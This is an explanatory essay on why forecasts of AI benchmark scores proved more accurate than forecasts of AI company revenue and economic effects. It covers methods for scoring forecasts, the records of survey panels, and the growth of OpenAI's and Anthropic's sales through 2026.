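# Why forecasts of AI capability and forecasts of AI economic returns came apart

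## What do these forecasts predict, and how can they be scored?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come in two broad kinds. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, most often as a score on a test. An economic forecast predicts how many firms will use AI, what they will pay for it, how much companies will spend on data centres, or how much output will rise. Between 2022 and 2026, executives, economists, AI researchers and amateurs made many predictions of both kinds for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

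Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most test scores, but their median forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. Effects on the economy as a whole are much harder to see. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) judged them difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations. How to interpret the difference in accuracy between the test-score and revenue forecasts matters for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

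Two groups of forecasters come up often. Superforecasters are people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments have been unusually accurate. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly for their predictions.

### From a test score to national output

A new AI capability affects the national accounts through several steps, and a forecaster can be right about one step and badly wrong about the next.

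| Step | What it covers | One indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What AI systems can do | Share of problems solved on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems |
| Adoption | Who uses them | Share of firms that tell a statistical agency they use AI |
| Revenue | What users pay | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude |
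| Investment | What companies spend to supply more AI | Yearly capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta |
| Productivity inside firms | What users get done | Customer enquiries resolved per hour of staff time |
| National output | What the whole economy produces | Growth in US output per hour worked |

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems and compare models over time. An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who say they use AI. It doesn't measure how much they use it, so a firm where one person occasionally drafts an email with AI counts the same as a firm where AI does most of the programming.

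The steps do not always happen in the table's order. Companies order chips and buildings for customers they do not have yet, so investment can come before revenue. Revenue also pays for more computing power, which makes better systems, which bring in more revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives this loop as one reason to watch AI sales so closely. Building a data centre, apart from whatever is imported, adds to national output in the year the builders do the work, before anyone has used the building.

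### Why an economic forecast is two forecasts

A forecast of economic growth in a world with AI depends on two judgments, one about what AI will be able to do and another about how far it will spread and what it will change. Karger and colleagues therefore call such predictions "joint forecasts." A single growth figure doesn't show what either judgment was.

Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both expect annual growth of 2.3%. Ana thinks rapid AI progress unlikely, at 10%, but expects 5% growth if it happens and 2% if it does not. Ben gives rapid progress 60%, and expects it to lift growth only from 2% to 2.5%:

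$$\text{Ana: } 0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3 \qquad \text{Ben: } 0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.3$$

Now suppose AI progress is rapid and growth comes in at 2.3%, matching both headline forecasts exactly. Judged on growth alone, Ana and Ben did equally well, even though Ana put low odds on the progress that occurred and greatly overrated its effect on growth, while Ben was roughly right on both counts.

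Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by describing slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, then asking people for the probability of each scenario and for growth within it. They told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, since regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use. An ability counted as achieved only if an AI system could match humans on cost and reliability. This demanding condition treats some of what people usually call adoption problems as limits on capability. The researchers found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from their forecasts of growth within each scenario.

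Revenue forecasts likewise combine two sources of growth, better models and the spread of existing models to more customers. You and Bye ask how much of the growth in AI sales comes from each. Spread slows once most of the likely buyers have bought, whereas better models may open new markets, so two forecasters who agree on this year's sales but not on the split can disagree widely about sales three years out.

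### Four meanings of "returns"

The economic returns to AI can mean AI companies' sales, the profit that AI companies and data-centre owners earn on their capital, output per worker at firms that use AI, or the productivity of a whole country. Good news about any one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Sales are usually reported as annualised revenue, or the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The simplest method, described in Wingfield's *Why Tech ‘Run Rates’ Should Raise Eyebrows*, is to multiply the last month's revenue by 12. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted in Willison (2026).

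For a firm that grows slowly, none of this matters much. For a firm that grows fast it matters a great deal. If revenue rises steadily by a factor of *g* over a year, the run rate at the end of that year exceeds the year's actual sales by a factor of

$$\frac{g \ln g}{g-1}$$

which is about 1.05 at 10% growth and 1.85 when revenue quadruples. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the company filing that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. That is $68 billion annualised, though the growth rates in the same report imply sales of less than $40 billion over the preceding twelve months. A forecaster who meant one figure and gets marked against the other will look foolish for no good reason.

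The companies' accounting methods make a smaller difference. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. For certain sales through partners, OpenAI records only the share it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites an insider's estimate that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total revenue by 6–10%.

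**Profit on capital.** Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as the four in the table. A company buys these assets once and uses them for years, while they wear out and newer equipment makes them obsolete, so comparing one year's capex with one year's sales is a poor test of profit. A better test is whether the asset earns what it must each year. In its simplest form, that amount is the asset's price times the sum of its depreciation rate and the required rate of return, according to the handbook chapter by the *Office of Productivity and Technology* at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A $10 billion data centre that loses 20% of its value a year, and whose owners want a 10% return, must bring in $3 billion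 a year beyond its running costs. Sales can rise without producing such a surplus. Nolan notes that in the quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

A firm's labour productivity is its output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts all hours on the job, including coffee breaks and machine downtime. So if an AI tool saves an accountant an hour a day and the accountant spends it on a longer coffee break, the accountant benefits but the firm's measured productivity doesn't change. Productivity rises if the accountant handles more clients in the same hours, or if the firm needs fewer hours for the same clients.

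**National productivity.** Statisticians calculate labour productivity for whole economies too, alongside total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. BLS connects the two measures roughly as follows:

$$\text{growth in output per hour} \approx \text{TFP growth} + \omega_K \times (\text{growth in capital per hour}) + \omega_L \times (\text{growth in workforce skill})$$

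where $\omega_K$ and $\omega_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. Say output per hour rises 2% in a year, capital per hour rises 3%, capital's share is one third and skills stay the same. Extra capital accounts for one point of the 2% and TFP for the other. A country can therefore raise its labour productivity by filling up with data centres while its TFP stands still, which is why a forecast of "productivity" is close to useless until the forecaster names the measure.

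BLS reports headline US productivity growth for each quarter at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace had lasted all year, so one strong quarter can look like a boom. Its business-sector figures also exclude government and non-profit institutions, because statisticians estimate the output of these institutions largely from what they pay their staff. If an AI system halves the paperwork in a tax office, the improvement may not show up in those figures.

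The same purchase can count differently under each of the four meanings. If a law firm spends $100 on an AI service, the developer's sales rise at once, but its profit depends on what the computing cost. The law firm's productivity depends on whether its lawyers now finish more work per hour. National output is the sum of value added, which is what each business sells minus what it buys from others. The developer's $100 of sales is also $100 of extra cost to the law firm, so if the law firm's own output stays the same, the purchase adds nothing to the national total.

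### Scoring a single number

For quantities with no upper limit, such as revenue or capex, the natural score is the outcome divided by the forecast (the outcome-to-forecast ratio). If someone forecasts that an AI company will reach $20 billion in annualised revenue and it reaches $50 billion, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

Percentage error is more familiar, but it favours low forecasts. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be 3,000% too high, so ranking forecasters by average percentage error rewards those who guess low. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, recommends the logarithm of the ratio between prediction and outcome, which treats a forecast of half the true value and a forecast of twice the true value as equally bad. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating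 Point Forecasts*, shows how large the bias can be by simulating a volatile asset worth 1 on average. A "pessimist" who predicted 0.05 every day had a percentage error about 18 times smaller than that of a statistician who knew exactly how the prices were generated.

Logarithms are also the right way to average these ratios. Ratios of 4 and 0.25 are misses of equal size in opposite directions, and averaging their logarithms gives a geometric mean of 1, which indicates no overall bias. Their ordinary mean is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts tend to be too low.

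The ratio of actual to predicted revenue can understate a forecaster's error unless it is reported with the starting revenue. If revenue was $10 billion when someone predicted $20 billion, and it then reached $40 billion, the ratio is only 2, but revenue doubled twice when the forecaster expected it to double once. The starting figure can also be out of date. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the organisers gave respondents a revenue baseline that relied on OpenAI figures several months old. This explains some of the shortfall in their forecasts, though not most of it, by Epoch's estimate.

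When a benchmark's maximum score is 100%, forecast errors should be measured in percentage points. If a forecaster predicts 60% and the best model gets 75%, the error is 15 points. The ratio of the actual score to the forecast would be misleading, because for a forecast of 90% it could never exceed 1.11, however badly the forecaster had underestimated progress. Subtraction has a milder version of this problem. A 90% forecast can be at most 10 points too low, so forecasters deserve little credit for small errors near 100%. Errors in forecasts of adoption rates and growth rates should also be measured in percentage points. Growth rates can be near zero or negative, which makes ratios extremely large or meaningless.

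Some benchmarks use a scale other than 0 to 100. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1, and Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.82. A forecast's error on such a benchmark is best reported in the benchmark's own units. The forecaster and the judge also need to agree in advance on the version of the test and on who runs it. The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, changed most of its tasks in a single update in July 2025, after people had made their forecasts.

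### Medians, intervals and unfinished forecasts

A median forecast means the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to land above the number as below it, so one miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A stronger sign of bias is outcomes landing mostly on one side of the medians across many questions. If the questions are independent, eight or more of ten outcomes would land above the medians by chance only about 5% of the time. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One unexpectedly good model can raise test scores, sales and chip orders together, so ten misses in the same direction may amount to two or three separate pieces of evidence.

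A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes two tests that epidemiologists apply to such intervals, which are how often they contain the outcome and how narrow they are. Both tests are needed because a revenue forecast of "between nothing and a trillion dollars" would almost always be right but of little use. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains a score that combines the two. For a 90% interval, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and lower is better.

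For the company that reached $50 billion in revenue, a forecaster whose interval ran from $12 billion to $40 billion scores 28 for the width plus 20 × 10 for the miss, or 228. A forecaster with a wider interval, from $5 billion to $80 billion, scores 75 and wins, because lower scores are better. If revenue had been $30 billion, the narrower interval would have won, 28 to 75.

Many surveys ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, as Karger and colleagues did on some questions, which gives a median and an 80% interval. Epoch AI found that only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals on revenue contained the true figure. Because that percentage comes from a single question, it measures how many respondents had allowed for such an outcome. Testing whether any one of them is habitually overconfident would take many questions per person.

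Ten-year forecasts made in 2023 or 2024, such as Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's contribution to TFP, which Karger and colleagues place at the sceptical end of the literature, cannot be scored until 2033 or 2034. At the end of 2026, we can only check whether they are on track, and that depends on the path the forecaster expected, which forecasters rarely spell out. If someone predicted in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by 10% by 2034, the gain by 2026 should be 2% if it builds evenly, but about 0.04% if it doubles every year until it reaches 10%. An observed gain of 0.5% would be far below the first figure and more than ten times the second.

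Even the 0.5% would be an estimate, because official statistics measure total productivity, not AI's share of it. To check a claim about what AI has added, economists first have to estimate what productivity would have been without AI, and they may still disagree about that long after 2034.

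## How well did forecasters predict what AI would be able to do?

Test scores are much easier to check than national productivity, and organised attempts to predict them began before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

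| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four such low probabilities are hard to explain as bad luck. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Even if the four could only happen together, the implied chance would be at most 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

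The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute attributes part of the formula's success to questions about slow-moving quantities, so the result is only weak evidence that extending trends would have predicted AI progress well.

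### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were forecasting only a year ahead. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The questions gave respondents the best current scores and asked them to predict the best scores at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

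Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So the respondents were people who took very rapid AI progress seriously.

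| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer chores | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

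Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks like the best of the five. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of 24%. People who had already answered had given a lower median forecast for the end of 2025, and o3 beat it before that year began. People who answered after the announcement guessed somewhat too high. The combined forecast was 40% because it pooled guesses that were too low with guesses that were too high.

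On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. The starting score was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents it was 35%, but later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which forecasters predicted scores that were too high. Several respondents argued that scores rise fast once they reach the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, and that AI companies were working hard on this test. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is a little puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. Some forecasts may have been too high because they started from o3's reported 72%, for which the model had five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only first attempts. The scenario *AI 2027*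 also started from 72% and forecast 85% for mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. These contained the result 87% of the time on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average is 81%, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. The same survey's intervals for AI companies' revenue were far less well calibrated.

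### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which began in June 2025. Its panel of 339 experts answers a new set of questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, respondents give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median.

For FrontierMath's three original tiers of difficulty, the panel started from a best score of 19%.

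| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, median forecast | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts, median forecast | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Experts, typical 75th percentile | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| Best score | 41% | 94% by September 2026 | |

The 2025 result was about ten points above the experts' median and right at their typical 75th percentile, which is an ordinary miss. The later forecasts failed badly, with AI systems passing the experts' 75th percentile for 2030 more than four years early. The 94% figure comes from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checked 18 months of AI predictions.

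Todd is on the panel and reports predicting 32% for the end of 2026. But the panel's questions covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably for 2025. If so, it was about nine points too low, and comparing it with the 94% figure from September 2026 makes it look much worse than it was.

The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

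The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 raised the best single score from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five.

The panel's other much-watched capability question was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed on 80% of tasks that take people three hours, however long the model itself takes.

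A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range of 27 to 170 minutes.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

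The experts' forecast amounts to one doubling every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the long-run pace for the 50% horizon since 2019. But progress had sped up after 2024. Todd blames the speed-up for many of the low forecasts, including Todd's own, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, and assuming a pace midway between the old and new trends turned out to be too slow.

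### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about problems that no human had solved. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about when AI will be able to do various tasks. In 2023, the researchers surveyed thought AI was 27 years from solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, VentureBeat reported. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd's account of the survey.

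The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years for an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced one after 21 months, on 8 September 2026 (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

LEAP's experts were closer, though still far off. In 2025 they gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates, and Todd gave 7% for 2027. Some of the low estimates reflected the prize rules more than views about AI. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding the money, and several panellists thought this almost ruled out the earlier dates.

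Most of the doubt was about ability, though. One mathematician on the panel argued that AI could apply known techniques but showed no sign of deep creativity. Others pointed out that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career. Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

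That gap closed quickly in 2026. In May an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had written it, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten new research problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that for seven of them, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

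AI still fails on most of the hardest questions people give it. Epoch AI keeps a list of 49 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five of them alone and another five with humans. These ten included one of the six problems whose solutions referees had rated beforehand as major advances, and one of the three whose solutions they had rated as breakthroughs.

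### Who was closest, and why most were low

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders predicted slightly too fast a pace. The gap between superforecasters and experts was large in 2022 but has since narrowed. The two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath and nearly identical ones for METR's time horizon. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030. The public's median forecast was 2037.

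The AI Digest respondents appear to have the best record, but they were forecasting one year ahead, while the 2022 tournament asked for forecasts two or three years ahead. FrontierMath performance at the end of 2025 allows a fairer comparison because both AI Digest and LEAP asked about it. The median forecast was 40% among AI Digest respondents, 31% among LEAP's experts and 27% among the public, and the result was 40.7%. LEAP's panellists guessed lower even though they answered about half a year later and had more recent evidence.

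Different starting points may explain part of this. AI Digest's respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of 24%, while LEAP's respondents saw a figure of 19% from Epoch AI's stricter testing. Long-run optimism probably doesn't explain it. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected this later, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

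A more general reason for low forecasts is the way people read a rising score. Todd admits to having missed that on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both are doublings. Suppose a score doubles at regular intervals, starting from 2%:

$$2,\ 4,\ 8,\ 16,\ 32,\ 64$$

A figure that starts at 2% and doubles five times reaches 64%. The first doubling adds two points and the fifth adds 32, so someone who sees the first step and expects two more points each time will predict only 12%.

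A score can't exceed 100%, so near the top it makes more sense to track the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. At low scores, doubling the odds almost doubles the score. At 50% it lifts the score to 67%, and at 90% only to 95%. If the odds double at a steady rate, the score follows an S-shaped curve, which is what some of LEAP's panellists had in mind. They disagreed about where on the curve FrontierMath stood at 19%, and the pessimists commonly thought the fastest progress was already over.

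On this measure, FrontierMath's odds roughly tripled between April 2025 and the end of that year, as the score rose from 19% to 41%. Another tripling over the next eight or nine months would have taken the score to about 67%. That projection is closer to the result than the experts' median forecast of 55% for the end of 2027, but it is still far below the 94% that AI reached, which took a more than twentyfold rise in the odds. Projecting from the odds would therefore have removed a good part of the error, and the rest came from an acceleration that few people had allowed for.

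Trend lines did better in a case where progress stayed steady. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a linear trend and projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026 the institute judged that they probably had, but *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the comparison used superforecasts from 2024.

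### Do the scores overstate what AI can usefully do?

Many people accept these results but doubt that they matter much, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In RE-Bench, for example, a model gets quick feedback on one problem at a time, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high RE-Bench score doesn't mean AI can automate research. Companies also tune their models to popular tests, and a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument without being able to prove it. METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, and many jobs require a rate above 80%.

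The forecasting surveys can't establish how well forecasters predicted what AI would be able to do, because the organisers grade predictions only against benchmark scores. Someone who predicted 40% on FrontierMath understood how fast scores on that benchmark were rising, but may have had no idea what such a score is worth to an engineering firm.

AI Digest also asked a few questions about practical ability. One was whether OpenAI would rate a model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 2025, which roughly means that the model could help someone with basic training create such a threat. The median forecast was a 30% chance, and Epoch AI counts it as having happened. Here too, respondents had expected too little. But OpenAI was rating its own product, and it rewrote its rating system in the middle of the year.

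Mathematics allows a better check, because people can compare test scores with real work. Nobody can train a model on the answer to an open problem, and AI began solving open problems in the same year that it mastered FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new maths papers acknowledging AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In this field, at least, the high scores came with useful ability. But a proof is unusually easy to check, and most office work can't be checked in the same way.

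LEAP comes closest to the wider question when it asks about whole jobs, such as running a company or replacing a customer-service team. Panellists predict whether the panel itself, when it votes at the end of 2030, will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. In 2025 the average expert gave "rapid" 23%. That figure is a guess about colleagues' future opinions, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected that it had presented the answers as direct forecasts of AI progress.

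## Why did AI companies' revenue beat almost every forecast?

Revenue is a test of AI's abilities outside benchmarks, because customers have to decide that a system is worth its price. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

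Sales have grown since then, though unevenly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic at about $81 billion at the end of October. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in late September, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the later drop to $50 billion partly to a different accounting treatment.

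| Forecast of annualised revenue | Predicted | Result | Outcome-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion so far | 1.5 so far |
| Todd: leading AI developers, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion so far, for OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.6 so far |

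Todd's forecast is the most likely to prove too high. Anthropic added about $5 billion a month between July and October. If it keeps that pace and OpenAI stays flat, the two companies together will end the year near $140 billion. The superforecasters' forecast would then be too low by a factor of about 1.6, and Todd's too high by about the same factor. His figure is for "frontier revenue", which may include other developers, and he expects the result to fall within the range he gave.

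The companies' own projections have missed in both directions. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and made $974 million. OpenAI's quarterly performance, however, was recently nearly 20% below its internal projections, EconoTimes reports.

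### Where the 2025 error came from

The AI Digest forecast of $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. The forecast had revenue growing 3.4 times from its starting figure, but actual revenue grew 4.75 times, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion.

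$$\frac{30.4}{16} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{\text{stale start: } 1.36} \times \underbrace{\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}}_{\text{faster growth: } 1.40} \;\approx\; 1.9$$

On a logarithmic scale, the old starting figure accounts for 48% of the error and faster growth for 52%. Epoch's $6.4 billion covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so including xAI would slightly increase the starting figure's share of the error.

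This calculation assumes respondents thought $4.7 billion was the figure for the end of 2024. Someone who knew it was from August would have been forecasting growth of 3.4 times over 16 months, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, revenue would have reached $6.4 billion by December 2024, as it did. That person's whole error would have come from expecting revenue to grow 2.5 times in 2025, when it grew 4.75 times. Epoch's reading of the respondents' comments gives this explanation some support, since many said they were extending growth of two to three times a year.

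Some respondents may have misunderstood the question and forecast the year's total sales instead of annualised revenue, but this probably mattered less. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total.

A better explanation is that respondents applied one growth rate to companies growing at very different speeds. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment site inter.capital. It was about $0.9 billion at the end of that year, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $81 billion in October 2026, so it has grown roughly tenfold each year. Tripling every company's revenue, the top of the range many respondents used, would have raised combined revenue from $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion. Tripling OpenAI's revenue and multiplying Anthropic's by ten would have given $25.5 billion,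 which removes more than half of the remaining error.

Few people would have expected a second year of tenfold growth, because growth that fast seldom lasts. But when one company grows much faster than another, it makes up more of their combined revenue each year, so the combined revenue can keep growing quickly even if each company's growth slows.

### What customers bought

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, the month after the AI Digest survey closed, and OpenAI launched coding agents in April and May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Respondents were therefore forecasting sales of products that neither company had launched. A coding agent reads a company's software, edits it, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes, so a programmer can give it a whole job. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* names Claude Code and business adoption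 as the main reasons Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first five months of 2026.

Coding agents also increased how much one customer could spend. A chat subscription costs a fixed amount per person, so sales depend on the number of subscribers. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude pay for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Sacra lists Anthropic's mid-range model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A coding job that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $12 before discounts, more than half the price of a $20 monthly subscription. A company can run thousands of such jobs without hiring anyone.

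In the first nine months of 2026, payments for usage made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions 21%. These figures come from Anthropic's October prospectus for its public share sale and the third-quarter results it added on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same documents that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers now pay about nine times what the same customers paid a year earlier.

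Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If existing customers increased their spending ninefold over a similar period, they supplied roughly three quarters of that revenue and new customers supplied the rest. On that assumption, most of the growth came from firms that were already buying, which partly answers You and Bye's question about how much growth comes from reaching new buyers. However, Claude may also have spread to more employees inside those firms.

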